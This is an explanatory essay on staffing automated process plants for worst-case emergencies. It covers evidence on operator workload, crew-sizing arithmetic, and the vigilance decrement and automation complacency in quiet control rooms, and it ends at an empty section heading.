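# Staffing automated plants for the worst case, and the problem of underused operators

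## What do operators do while an automated plant runs normally?

Process plants, such as oil refineries, chemical works, paper mills and power stations, make their products by moving, heating, mixing and reacting materials. Automatic controls make most of the small adjustments that keep a plant steady, while a few operators in a control room watch the controls and step in when something happens that the controls cannot correct. The crew on shift has to be large and skilled enough to handle a bad emergency, though such emergencies are rare. Engineers and psychologists have long worried that operators with too little to do the rest of the time may be slow or out of practice when an emergency happens.

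The concern about underused operators assumes that they have very little work while an automated plant runs normally. The field evidence for this is limited and mixed. Quiet is a poor guide to workload, but a visitor to a control room would probably conclude from it that the operators have little to do. The psychologist Annette Kluge (2014) writes in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems* that quietness is the first thing one notices there, with soft voices, shaded light and somebody pointing at a screen and perhaps changing a value.

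### The layers of control in one plant

For an experiment on alarm handling, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. A pump sends liquid methanol from a storage tank through a heater, where it turns to gas and joins a compressed gas stream. The mixture warms to about 200°C and enters the reactor. Heat exchangers then cool the product, and water absorbs it as the two flow in opposite directions through a column called the absorber.

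As the pump draws methanol out of the storage tank, the pressure inside falls. If it fell too far, air would get in and the tank might even implode, so a valve lets in nitrogen to fill the space. An automatic controller runs this valve in a feedback loop, repeatedly measuring the pressure, comparing it with a target value (the set point), and adjusting the valve to reduce the difference. Other loops do the same for flows, temperatures and levels throughout a plant, and together they correct for continual small disturbances.

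Someone has to choose the value that each control loop holds, such as the reactor temperature. The choice affects how much money the plant makes, because a side reaction turns some of the methanol into carbon monoxide and lowers the yield. Choosing set points for the best yield, quality and energy use is called optimisation. Kluge counts it among the operator's goals, along with keeping the process steady, avoiding breakdowns and recovering from them. Many plants leave part of it to software, usually called advanced control, which adjusts several loops together.

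When a measurement drifts past a limit despite all this, an alarm sounds. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lead process safety metrics* defines an alarm as the sign of a problem that requires operator action. The low-pressure alarm on the methanol tank only alerts the operator, who then has to deal with the problem.

The alarms are backed up by a protective system, automatic equipment that shuts the plant down when it reaches a safety limit. *Control systems*, from the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes this system from process control. Process control keeps the plant within its normal operating limits, while trips, interlocks and emergency shutdowns keep it within the wider limits of safety. In the formaldehyde plant, a pressure switch triggers the shutdown without anyone having to make a judgement. But a shutdown loses production, and restarting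 the plant is expensive, so operators usually try to fix the problem after the alarm sounds and before the trip.

Amazu and colleagues designed three faults that automation leaves to the operator. In the easiest, the tank's pressure controller fails and the operator has to work the nitrogen valve by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply fails and the backup starts slowly, so the operator must also regulate the pump to keep the pressure up in the meantime. The hardest is a fault in the cooling water downstream of the reactor. A field operator, who works out among the equipment, has to repair it, and the console operator must keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while many alarms go off. Amazu and colleagues explain that plants rarely automate recovery from an alarm because the possible causes vary too much. People are left to handle, roughly, faults in the automatic controls,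 faults in the equipment those controls depend on, and anything that somebody has to go and look at.

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A person sets goals for automatic controls, watches them and intervenes when needed. *A Taxonomy of the Nuclear Plant Operator's Role*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory paper from the early 1980s by Kisner, Fullerton and colleagues, takes the idea from the engineer Thomas Sheridan and describes the operator as an outer feedback loop around the automatic inner ones. The operator no longer controls the plant continuously, but monitors it, plans and solves problems. The further out a loop is, the less often and less quickly it has to respond, which is why people suspect operators of being idle.

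### Three meanings of "underused"

An abnormal condition is a plant state that the automatic controls cannot correct, so a person must step in. Examples are the jammed pressure controller and a runaway reactor. Utilisation is the operator work the plant requires in a given period, divided by the work the crew could do in that period. Underuse means low utilisation over long periods, with few chances to use the skills needed in an emergency.

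Calling operators "underused" can mean that they take few actions, exert little mental effort, or get little practice of emergency skills. Counting valve movements, set-point changes and acknowledged alarms measures only their actions. An operator may spend ten minutes comparing three readings to decide whether a falling pressure is real or the sensor has gone bad, and touch nothing. Kisner and colleagues list this checking of signals as a task in its own right and remark that people often overlook it as part of the job. A count of actions therefore cannot show that operators exert little mental effort. How busy operators are also doesn't show how much they practise emergency skills. Someone who spends the whole day on the telephone to maintenance crews may go years without handling a reactor trip, while an operator with an idle console may regularly rehearse one on a simulator.

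Writers on the subject slide between these meanings, and the evidence for each comes from different places.

### How often operators have to step in

The best-known study of this question began with complaints about alarms. In 1992 the control-system maker Honeywell formed a task force on alarm management with people from several of its customers, including engineers from Shell, BP and Chevron. Some of them said that alarms were a symptom of a larger problem. The control system worked well in steady running, but when there was a disturbance it couldn't handle, operators had trouble noticing the problem, understanding it and acting in time. Bullemer and Reising describe what followed in *Managing Human Reliability*. Between September 1993 and February 1994, a team under Bullemer spent five days at each of five plants in North America and Europe. The team watched operators at work and held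 structured interviews with operators, supervisors, engineers, managers, and maintenance and automation specialists. The results persuaded several competing companies to found the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, which has worked on the problem ever since.

The team found that abnormal situations occurred almost daily in most large plants. Most were small. For example, an automatic controller might reach the end of its range and start to cycle, so the operator would switch it to manual, or someone might enter a wrong set point. Staff handled these skilfully, with little effect on the plant. Some upsets spoiled product or cut production, fewer forced a shutdown, and fewer still damaged equipment, released material or hurt people. Problems were more likely during start-ups, shutdowns, and changes of feed or product grade, and where management ran the plant close to its design limits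 to get more out of it. This last practice was common and led to more manual intervention.

This suggests that operators don't wait months for something to happen. Serious emergencies are rare, but abnormal conditions are routine. Still, "almost daily" is the rate for a whole plant, not for each operator. In a plant with four consoles and three shifts a day (invented but plausible numbers), one upset a day would average one for every twelve console shifts. The frequency is also uncertain. Bullemer and Reising note that the plants' reporting systems mostly recorded major upsets with safety implications, so the daily figure presumably rests on what people told the team and what the team saw in a week.

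The small upsets did not seem to prepare operators for larger ones either. Operators at all the sites said they did not feel comfortable running the plant in abnormal situations, given their training on the computer-based control system. Several added that it was hard to remember how to control the process themselves while advanced control was running it. Some of that discomfort probably arose because Honeywell's customers were then replacing pneumatic panels with computer consoles, and much of the equipment was new to its users. The remark about advanced control is harder to attribute to unfamiliar equipment, because it describes people losing touch with a task that software is doing for them.

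### What monitoring consists of

Between upsets, operators monitor the plant. People usually assume this is a vigilance task, in which the difficulty is staying attentive through long uneventful periods to catch a rare signal. Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns tested that assumption by watching and interviewing operators during normal running at two Canadian nuclear plants. One control room had almost entirely hard-wired analogue instruments, and the other had slightly more computer technology.

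Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, a summary of the study, concludes that such monitoring is closer to problem-solving than to vigilance. Readings and indications changed all the time, mostly for reasons that did not matter. Mumaw, Roth and colleagues report in *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* that the hard part was picking out the changes worth pursuing. Operators had worked out ways of doing this that the designers had not provided, which Roth calls "finishing the design". They made important information stand out, suppressed meaningless changes, created indications that the control room lacked, and arranged the interface to reduce their mental load.

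The active monitoring was found in Canada, at the automated end of the industry, where one would least expect it. Kisner and colleagues single out the designers of Canada's CANDU reactors for choosing highly automatic, computer-driven control, whereas the US Navy relied heavily on its crews.

In a follow-up study at a newer plant with more automation and more computer displays, the researchers observed eleven operators for about 88 hours in total, or roughly one eight-hour shift each. *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?* (Vicente, Roth and Mumaw, 2001) reports that these operators used much the same monitoring strategies as those in the older control rooms, though they generally carried them out through different behaviour. An earlier paper on the same observations, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, adds that operators regulated their workload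 to keep it within what they could handle. Operators with nothing to do would not need to do this, so their workload must sometimes come close to a limit even when the plant is running normally.

These studies show that operators can be working even when they touch nothing. They do not show how busy operators are, because the researchers set out to describe how people monitor, not to measure how much of a shift monitoring fills. Some of the effort was also a response to poor displays. A control room that filtered out meaningless changes would presumably remove that work, and might leave operators with less to do.

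Kisner and colleagues cite an old study of 381 American reactor operators in which monitoring took up to 36 per cent of working time. In their classification, the rest of the job includes planning, diagnosis, testing equipment, keeping records, directing staff, and coordinating plant security and fire protection. Much of this is real work that descriptions of operators as screen watchers leave out, but little of it exercises the skills needed in an emergency.

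### Load by the hour

Alarm counts are a crude measure of how much a plant demands of its operators. In 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG's industry briefing note *Alarm handling* reports that the plant's control room had been getting 300 to 400 alarms a day, or two to three every ten minutes. In Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance*, the human-factors engineer David Strobhar calls ten alarms in ten minutes a very conservative limit for one person and thinks 20 to 25 may be possible with good operators and good displays. Ordinary alarms at the gas plant would therefore have taken up about a quarter of one operator's capacity by the lower limit, or about a tenth by the higher one. During one incident, the plant produced 8,500 alarms at twelve a minute, twelve times the lower limit.

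The everyday figure of 300 to 400 alarms probably overstates the work, because operators at the gas plant routinely ignored alarms. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* cites a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten in which only 7 per cent of alarms led to any operator action, even though the textbook definition of an alarm requires one. If the same share had held at the gas plant, operators would have taken about 21 to 28 actions a day. That is a low number, though it combines figures from two unrelated plants and so indicates only an order of magnitude.

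Measurements of workload by time of day are scarcer. For *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators* (2015), Jensen sat in the control room of a nuclear plant through three day, three evening and three night shifts. Every 20 minutes he gave each reactor operator a form to rate their alertness and their workload over the preceding 20 minutes, which produced 560 pairs of ratings. The workload scale ran from 0 ("nothing to do") through 2 (light activity), 4 (moderate activity with considerable spare time) and 6 (busy but manageable) to 12 (overloaded).

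Jensen's interest was in whether being busy keeps people alert, so his tables give average alertness for each half of each shift and no average workload. The missing averages are recoverable. For each half shift he fitted a straight line that predicts alertness from workload, and a line fitted in the ordinary way (by least squares) always passes through the point where both variables take their mean. Hence

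mean workload = (mean alertness − intercept) ÷ slope.

For the second half of the night, this gives (4.83 − 4.033) ÷ 0.368, or about 2.2. The same calculation for the other half shifts gives the rest of the table.

| Half shift | Hours | Pairs of ratings | Mean workload, 0 to 12 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, first half | 07:00–11:00 | 88 | 4.3 |
| Day, second half | 11:00–15:00 | 84 | 3.6 |
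| Evening, first half | 15:00–19:00 | 100 | 2.8 |
| Evening, second half | 19:00–23:00 | 94 | 2.2 |
| Night, first half | 23:00–03:00 | 99 | 3.4 |
| Night, second half | 03:00–07:00 | 95 | 2.2 |

The average workload rating did not reach "busy" at any time of day. Even its peak, early in the day shift, was close to the level defined on the form as leaving considerable spare time. The rating fell to "light activity" late in the evening and again before dawn. The night shift as a whole (about 2.8) was no less busy than the evening shift (about 2.5), which doesn't fit well with the common view of night as the idle time. These are self-ratings from nine shifts at one plant, and an operator who thinks hard about a few readings may still tick "light activity". The ratings are consistent with the Canadian findings, since monitoring may be skilled and active when it happens and still leave much of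 the shift free.

The Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) guidance page *Workload* says that too little work can harm performance as well as too much. It gives "underload in nightshift control room operators" as an example of how workload depends on working patterns, but provides no figures. Kluge's account suggests a reason for the underload. Weekdays are full of maintenance projects, with engineers, craftsmen and managers all dealing with the shift team. At night those people go home, so the operators have fewer questions to answer and less paperwork, but they also have less expert help and more responsibility. HSE also suggests issuing permits to work, the written authorisations for maintenance jobs, over several periods instead of only at the start of the shift. This advice implies that work tends to bunch there, and Jensen's day shift was indeed busiest in its first half.

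### Where the premise holds

The premise that operators are underused, in the sense that they take few actions, is reasonable for a continuous plant in steady production, away from its design limits, in the evening and before dawn. Jensen's ratings support it directly for one nuclear station. It is wrong during start-ups, shutdowns and changes of feed or grade, and weaker when a plant is running at full capacity. It should also be weaker in batch plants, which make short runs of many products through more processing steps, because the transitions that cause trouble are routine there. That last point is an inference from what Bullemer's team found on its plant visits, and nobody in this literature seems to have measured it.

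The premise that operators are underused is shakier as a claim about mental effort, and the nuclear field studies are evidence against applying it generally. It looks strongest as a claim about practice, since serious emergencies are rare almost by definition and operators don't practice for them by handling permits and small upsets. Plants differ even in this, because operators can also practice off shift. The operators Jensen studied spent five of every 30 working days in training.

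Elsewhere, it is mostly assumed that operators have long quiet periods. Thornburg, Peterse and Liu open their simulator study, *Operator Performance in Long Duration Control Operations*, by stating that long spells of low task load are typical of nuclear control rooms, then study the effects. Amazu and colleagues also assume extended periods of monitoring in advanced automated plants. Both may well be right. But the argument about underused crews has much of its practical force at refineries and chemical works at night, and the only support there is a regulator's passing remark and a plausible inference from which staff have gone home.

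## Why is the crew sized for the worst case?

If operators have time to spare on most nights, a plant could apparently manage with fewer of them. It keeps the full crew because of what they would have to do in an emergency. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- Some emergencies need people, because automatic controls and protective systems can't deal with them alone.
- Nobody knows when such an emergency will happen.
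- Part of the work has to be finished before anyone else could reach the plant and help.
- The owner, the regulator or the public won't tolerate what happens if nobody does the work.
- So the people who would do it must already be there, at every hour of the day and night.

Canada's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), expects every large nuclear site to have a standing crew, the workers available at all times. Its *REGDOC-2.2.5, Minimum Staff Complement* says this crew should be able to respond to all credible events, including those that take the most staff. Dolecki and McRobbie write in *Minimum Shift Complement* that, for a reactor, this means being able to "control, cool and contain" it after any such event.

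Two American fires in 1991 show why the premises about timing and outside help are plausible. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission described both in a warning to plant owners, *Information Notice No. 91-77* (1991). At 11:50 p.m. on 15 June, lightning struck the switchyard of the Yankee-Rowe nuclear station. It started a fire, cut off outside power, tripped the reactor and knocked out the normal telephones. The staff on duty had difficulty classifying the event and notifying people while also responding to it. Seven weeks earlier, hydrogen had caught fire in the main generator at Maine Yankee. Operators from another shift were available immediately, but some staff had to join the fire brigade, and the control room was so busy that it failed to notify some key emergency personnel. Calling for help adds to the crew's work when they are busiest, and the telephones may not be working.

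### When the premises fail

The argument for sizing the crew for the worst case is weakest where a plant can stop safely and cheaply, because a protective system can then stop it and the worst result of having nobody there is some lost output. A driverless metro can run without staff on board because a train in trouble can come to a safe halt. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, contrasts this with a chemical plant, where a shutdown loses production and many accidents happen during stopping and restarting. At a nuclear station, stopping doesn't end the emergency, because the fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor trips and somebody has to make sure it stays cool.

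Slow events undermine the premise about outside help, because if the trouble takes a day to become dangerous, the plant can call people in from home. Recall works when the time to notice the problem, fetch the staff and do the work adds up to less than the time available. It is easy to be too optimistic about this. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements* (2004), a guide for process plants with major hazards, includes an example timeline for a leak that may catch fire. The fire service responds quickly, but firefighters aren't in position to put out a fire until 54 minutes after the leak starts. If the leak is likely to ignite sooner, the plant can't rely on them.

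Plants schedule some of their riskiest periods, such as start-ups, so they can bring in extra people just for those times. In 2005 an explosion wrecked part of BP's Texas City refinery during a start-up. The official investigation, quoted in Human Factors 101's *Staffing levels & Workload*, criticised the site for having too few staff to handle the console operator's workload at that time. A bigger permanent crew would have been one remedy, but so would a second console operator for that one shift.

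Whether an emergency needs people depends on what the plant has automated. Strobhar gives an example in Chemical Processing's *Expert Insights on Calculating Operator Needs in The Chemical Industry* (2023). To cut off the fuel to a fired heater (a large gas-burning furnace) in an emergency, the console operator used to close a control valve. That valve doesn't seal completely, so a field operator then had to block the line by hand, or the firebox could explode. Now a protective system closes the line in two places and vents the gas between them, and the operator is only a backup.

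Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, tested the premise on a standard simulation of a chemical process. In 39 runs with various disturbances and changes of target, the basic control loops let the plant reach a shutdown limit 15 times. When a large language model supervised the loops, choosing from a fixed menu of corrections, the plant never reached one. A conventional advanced controller did equally well, and so did a fixed table of rules in the 15 dangerous runs. These upsets therefore didn't require a person or a language model. But Alhazmi had chosen dangerous upsets from which the advanced controller could recover, and none of the corrections involved going out to fix equipment, so we can conclude little from the test about emergencies that need repairs in the field.

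### How many people the emergency needs

Where all the premises hold, the plant still has to decide how many people to keep. A rough answer comes from dividing the work by the time. Call one operator working for one minute an operator-minute. For each emergency scenario:

crew = operator-minutes of work ÷ (minutes available × highest tolerable loading), rounded up.

The highest tolerable loading is the largest share of each operator's time that planners may fill with tasks. It has to be below 100 per cent because people get interrupted, mishear instructions and need to check their work. Planners calculate the crew size needed for every scenario and use the largest.

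In an invented example, a plant in normal running produces enough work to occupy 0.3 of an operator. Its worst emergency involves 45 operator-minutes of work that the crew must finish within 15 minutes, at a loading of no more than 80 per cent. That requires 45 ÷ (15 × 0.8) = 3.75 operators, so the plant needs four. In normal running, their utilisation is 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 per cent.

Small changes to the emergency make a large difference:

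| Change to the example | Calculation | Crew | Normal utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 ÷ (15 × 0.8) = 3.75 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Operators may work at 100% loading | 45 ÷ (15 × 1.0) = 3 | 3 | 10% |
| Automation takes over 15 operator-minutes | 30 ÷ (15 × 0.8) = 2.5 | 3 | 10% |
| The crew has 30 minutes | 45 ÷ (30 × 0.8) = 1.9 | 2 | 15% |

Doubling the time halves the crew, which is why slow plants can have small ones. None of these changes makes the operators busy, though.

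The crew also gets very little practice. Suppose the emergency happens once a year on average, and five crews take turns on shift so that someone is always there. The plant then employs 20 operators to have four on duty, and each crew faces an average of one emergency every five years. If emergencies occur at random, the chance that a crew sees none is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, over five years and about 14 per cent over ten.

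The low utilisation comes mostly from assuming that the emergency is much busier than normal running. In the example, the emergency produces work at ten times the normal rate, enough to fully occupy three operators instead of 0.3. Ignoring the rounding, normal utilisation is the tolerable loading times the normal rate of work divided by the emergency rate. If an upset only doubled the work, a crew sized for it would be about 40 per cent utilised in normal running, which few people would call idle. Human Factors 101 quotes the Texas City investigation as citing a study in which workload "more than doubled" in upsets. The investigation also noted BP's own assessment that routine duties took up nearly all of the console operator's time. So a plant can size its crew for emergencies without leaving anyone underused if the emergency peak is low or the normal work is heavy.

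### Why dividing work by time is too simple

Tasks in a real emergency have to be done in order, but the formula treats them as work that any operator can take on at any moment. *Validation of the Minimum Staff Complement for the NRU Reactor* (Dadashi, Dadashi and Hughes, 2016) sets out the steps for a fire at a Canadian research reactor. Someone tells the senior shift engineer where the fire is, the engineer trips the reactor and then tells an electrician which breakers to open, and the electrician opens them. Sending three more electricians wouldn't make this any faster, because each step has to wait for the one before it.

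The order in which steps must be done can raise the number of operators needed. Suppose four of the 45 operator-minutes in the example are diagnosis, which one person has to finish before anyone can start anything else. At 80 per cent loading, the diagnosis takes five minutes. The crew then has ten minutes for the other 41 operator-minutes, and 41 ÷ (10 × 0.8) is 5.1, so it needs six operators instead of four. If the longest chain of steps that must be done in sequence takes 18 minutes, no crew of any size can finish in 15, and the plant has to shorten the chain or make the emergency develop more slowly.

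Specialized skills also raise the number of operators needed. Suppose 25 of the 45 operator-minutes are for console operators and 20 are for field operators, and neither can do the other's job. Rounding up separately gives three console operators and two field operators. Suppose another emergency needs one console operator and four field operators. Each emergency needs five people, but a plant that has to be ready for either needs three console operators and four field operators, so a crew sized by the largest total would be two people short.

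Shoukas, Vieira and Phyland describe in *Implementation of CNSC Regulatory Guide G-323 at Pickering Nuclear Generating Station* how a Canadian nuclear station calculated its crew size. The station took the largest number needed in each category of staff, even where the numbers came from different accidents. It also allowed for waiting, since an operator may have to stand by until power returns or a piece of equipment changes state, and can't do another job in the meantime.

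Crew size also depends on where people have to be. Strobhar mentions cases where a valve is ten feet from the display that shows its effect, so one person has to turn the valve while another reads the screen. The Energy Institute also points to the time it takes to walk to the job with the right tools, and reminds assessors that nobody can be in two places at once.

Planners sometimes forget that one person can't be in two places at once, so a crew can look big enough on paper because the same person is counted twice. When Strobhar first asked plant staff to talk through an emergency, they kept describing tasks that "somebody" would do. He called these people ghost operators and insisted on knowing who they were. He didn't count trained colleagues from the next unit either, because they might be busy or absent. The NRC found a similar problem after the 1991 fires. NRC's *Issue 175* records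 that some plants had also given their operators fire-fighting and security duties, and that the federal rule on minimum staffing covered only licensed operators, leaving out other people who might be needed in an emergency.

Official methods for assessing crews deal with these complications more through timelines and drills than through a formula. But the simple division is still useful for finding the minimum crew size. If it gives four, three people can't do the work within the tolerable loading, however well they organise it.

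### Which case is the worst?

The "worst" case here is the one that gives the crew the most work in the least time. The accident that would do the most damage may need fewer people, for instance because a protective system handles most of it. The Energy Institute treats hazardous incidents as the worst case for staffing because they often bring high workload, stress and reliance on communication, and because the crew has to respond quickly. The emergency that requires the most communication may not be the one that requires the fastest response. In choosing a test for the research reactor, Dadashi and colleagues looked at how much information and communication each task needed, how many systems it involved, how quickly the operators had to act, and how much it mattered for safety.

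The Pickering station, which has two groups of reactors, A and B, planned for the wrong worst case for years. Before 2010 it based its minimum crew on a loss-of-coolant accident, in which the water that cools the fuel escapes, assuming that this would need the most staff because several teams had to coordinate. Shoukas and colleagues analysed four demanding scenarios in detail and found that an earthquake would need more people. It would affect both groups of reactors at once, and staff would have to leave the Pickering B control room, which was not built to withstand an earthquake, and work from secondary control areas. This scenario required 78 people, so the station's existing minimum of 82 on shift, including maintenance and emergency staff, was enough.

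A worst case has no natural limit, because another failure, such as a fire, can always be added to whatever emergency a plant prepares for. A crew big enough for everything imaginable would be unreasonably large, so regulators limit the worst case to "credible" emergencies. In practice, the limit comes from a list of accidents that the plant has agreed to withstand. Pickering started from such a list and considered only combinations of failures within eight hours, on the assumption that by then the plant would be stable or more staff would have arrived. This is a sensible limit, but somebody chose it, and a different choice could have led to a different crew.

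Probability can sometimes help a plant decide which combinations of emergencies to staff for. In the four-operator example, a second, unrelated emergency would begin during those 15 minutes only about once in 35,000 years, because 15 minutes is one 35,000th of a year. Few plants would pay for eight operators to cover that. But if an earthquake or a power failure can cause both emergencies, they will coincide as often as that event happens. Under CNSC guidance, plants with several reactors should test their crews against such events, including earthquakes and the loss of outside power. It seems right to prepare for shared causes and ignore unrelated coincidences, but plants have to know which causes are shared.

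A minimum crew may have few people to spare even in an emergency it was sized for. When Pickering rehearsed its response to an earthquake, group B needed 19 operations staff and had 24. Group A needed 20 at the busiest moment, about an hour in, and its minimum crew was 20, so anything somewhat worse than the planned earthquake would have left it short.

### Whether more people are worth having

Treating failure as intolerable can hide the question of whether preventing it is worth the money. Strobhar puts the cost of one post, staffed around the clock, at $300,000 to $600,000 a year. In the example, normal work would justify one operator and the emergency requires four, so the three extra posts cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million a year. They pay for themselves if they prevent a loss larger than that every year. If the emergency happens once in 20 years, the loss they prevent would have to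 be at least $18 million to $36 million.

Strobhar doesn't think every task should go through this calculation. He suggests asking what would happen if nobody were there to do the task. If the result would be an injury, a release to the environment or the destruction of expensive equipment, the plant needs the person. If restarting would take two days instead of one, management can weigh the lost day against the wage bill. This is a good way to remove unimportant tasks from the emergency total. It doesn't establish how unlikely an injury must be before a plant may stop staffing against it, so cost still affects which events the plant treats as credible.

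Besides costing money, having maintenance workers ready for an emergency at night may make maintenance slightly worse, and perhaps lead to more faults. Workers on rotating shifts are unavailable on many weekdays, when most maintenance happens. Berntson and Budau (2009), in *Implementing Maintenance Complement Changes and Experience with Regulatory Guide G-323*, report that the nuclear company Bruce Power wanted fewer maintenance staff on rotating shifts, partly so that more of the work would happen by day, when mistakes are less likely.

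Extra people also make work for each other. They have to be told what is happening, and the Energy Institute points out that people can't do anything else while they are communicating. As a crude calculation, suppose each pair of operators in the example has to talk for half a minute, which uses one operator-minute. Four people form six pairs, so the work grows from 45 to 51 operator-minutes, but four people can do only 48 in the time available. Five people can manage it. If each pair has to talk for a full minute, however, no crew is large enough, because beyond a certain size each newcomer adds more talking than working time.

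Real crews avoid most of this by passing messages through a supervisor, who can then become the bottleneck. That is roughly what happened at Pickering, where the rehearsal had enough people overall, but the shift manager, the two kinds of shift supervisor and the licensed reactor operators reported high workload. At the research reactor, too, the heaviest load fell on the senior shift engineer and the operator at the alarm desk. The objection means that adding junior staff may not help senior staff, who need some of their work taken away, but it doesn't show that a plant can run with fewer people than the formula gives.

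### Who has said that this leaves operators underused?

Official guidance doesn't usually connect staffing for emergencies with operators having too little to do. HSE's *Human factors* guidance on workload warns about too little work and tells companies to assess workload for emergencies as well as for normal running. It doesn't add that staffing for emergencies may leave operators underused. CNSC guidance says the crew's workload in an emergency should be achievable but sets no minimum workload for the rest of the time. Human Factors 101, the website of a former HSE inspector, comes closer to making the connection. It warns against basing staff numbers on normal workload alone, describes control rooms as having long quiet periods broken by extreme workload, and says that low workload can reduce attention. However, it doesn't attribute the quiet periods to staffing for the worst case.

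In a 2023 interview with Chemical Processing, Strobhar says that a large continuous plant always needs enough field operators to bring it to a stable condition after an upset, but may not have enough routine work to keep them busy. The plant can't cut their number, he says, because "They're there for that special, hopefully, rare condition". Staff at one plant told him that they had to live with this. He also mentions plants where routine work alone sets the size of the crew, so he doesn't regard underuse as inevitable. He bases this on 45 years in the business and gives no measurements.

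Seven years earlier, according to Control Global's *Leverage human strengths in operational design* (2016), he told a conference that the traditional response to alarm floods, adding console operators, doesn't work because it leaves them with too little to do, and that "bored operators are poor operators". He went further there than in the later interview by saying that staffing for upsets makes operators worse at their jobs. He concluded that companies should staff their consoles for steady running and design the automation to cope with upsets.

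The two positions are compatible if field crews have to be large because valves are far apart, while software can take over much of the work at a console. But the advice about consoles is safe only once the automation has removed that work. If all the work in the four-operator example were console work, one operator could do 12 of the 45 operator-minutes in time, and the automation would have to do the other 33.

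## What does a long quiet period do to an operator's response?

Strobhar's claim that bored operators are poor operators covers several failures that develop at very different speeds. People watching for rare signals start to miss more of them within half an hour. People supervising a machine that always behaves the same way soon check it less. Over a shift, operators may lose track of what the plant is doing, and over months or years they may forget how to diagnose a fault. HSE lists boredom, reduced alertness and loss of situation awareness together as effects of too little work. But the differences matter, because an alarm that can get a daydreaming operator's attention can't restore a lost skill.

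### Missing signals on a long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The radar observers were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second and had to respond when it jumped two steps at once, which it did twelve times in each half-hour. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

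Many later experimenters found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a 1993 report edited by Beverly Huey and Christopher Wickens, reviews their work. The decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. If that holds in a control room, the decrement is a reason to worry about any long watch, but an operator five hours into a quiet shift should detect signals about as well as one who has been watching for 40 minutes.

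Missing a signal doesn't always mean failing to see it. Signal detection theory separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from the background) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report one). If H is the share of signals someone reports and F is the share of non-signals they report by mistake, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Suppose a watcher begins by reporting 84 per cent of signals and 16 per cent of non-signals. The sensitivity is 1 + 1 = 2. Later the same person reports 69 per cent of signals and 7 per cent of non-signals, which gives 0.5 + 1.5, or 2 again. This watcher now misses almost twice as many signals but can tell them apart as well as before, and has only become more reluctant to report them.

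Many of the experiments reviewed in the National Academies chapter show this pattern, perhaps because people learn during the session how rare the signals are. Sensitivity itself seems to decline only in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly or the watcher has to compare each event with one held in memory.

Control room operators could quite plausibly grow more reluctant to respond. The Canadian nuclear operators had learned that most changes on their displays meant nothing, and operators at the Australian gas plant routinely ignored alarms. An operator with that experience may see the one reading that matters and dismiss it. Being more alert wouldn't help much, because the operator has reasonably concluded from many false leads that a change probably means nothing.

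A control room differs from Mackworth's clock in other ways. His signals came every two and a half minutes on average, far more often than serious plant emergencies, and people detect signals less well when they are rarer. But people detect signals better when they are stronger or last longer, up to about four seconds, and their performance generally declines less when they are listening than when they are looking. An alarm that sounds until somebody acknowledges it has all these advantages.

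Studies of complicated displays have given contradictory results. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, their detection declined from the first signal. Adams and his associates gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, although the watchers still missed signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider found that the decline disappeared once several hundred practice trials had made a detection task automatic, but persisted in tasks that took deliberate effort. This suggests that experienced operators' detection should decline less for familiar trouble than for an unfamiliar combination of readings. Researchers have since observed the vigilance decrement in tasks based on train driving and industrial process control, as well as in radar and clock watching. In a plant, the decrement probably matters most for faults that set off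 no alarm, such as a slow drift or a sensor stuck at a normal value.

### Checking a reliable machine too little

Complacency means checking automation less than its real failure rate warrants. The usual explanation is that people have limited attention and direct it where it seems needed, so they give little to a machine that never surprises them.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people and a simple flight simulator. In four 30-minute sessions, each person steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the person was supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some people, either high or low, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes,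 people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at catching what it missed.

Some people with a constant routine had one that consistently performed poorly, so excessive trust in a good machine can't be the whole explanation. It may be enough that people no longer have a reason to think about the machine.

When monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This complicates the argument about underused crews, because people with less to do checked the automation better. It suggests that complacency is more of a risk on a day shift, with permits to issue and telephones to answer, than on a quiet night with little to do except watch. But each session lasted only 30 minutes, and someone who monitors well for that long may not do so for six hours.

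The simulated routine also failed far more often than a plant's controllers do. Molloy and Parasuraman addressed this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) by having the automation fail only once per session. This is a better model of a plant, where an operator may go a whole career without seeing a particular controller fail. People were less likely to catch the failure if it came late in the session rather than early, at least when they had other tasks to do.

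Rare failures also make complacency harder to identify. Suppose a sensor fails without warning once every two years, and comparing it with a second reading takes 30 seconds. An operator who checked every hour would make 17,520 checks, taking 146 hours, for each failure found. That is worth doing if a missed failure would wreck a reactor, but if it would only slightly spoil a batch, an operator who seldom checks is being sensible. Calling operators complacent therefore requires a standard for how often they should have checked, because a missed failure alone doesn't show that they checked too rarely.

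### Losing track of the plant

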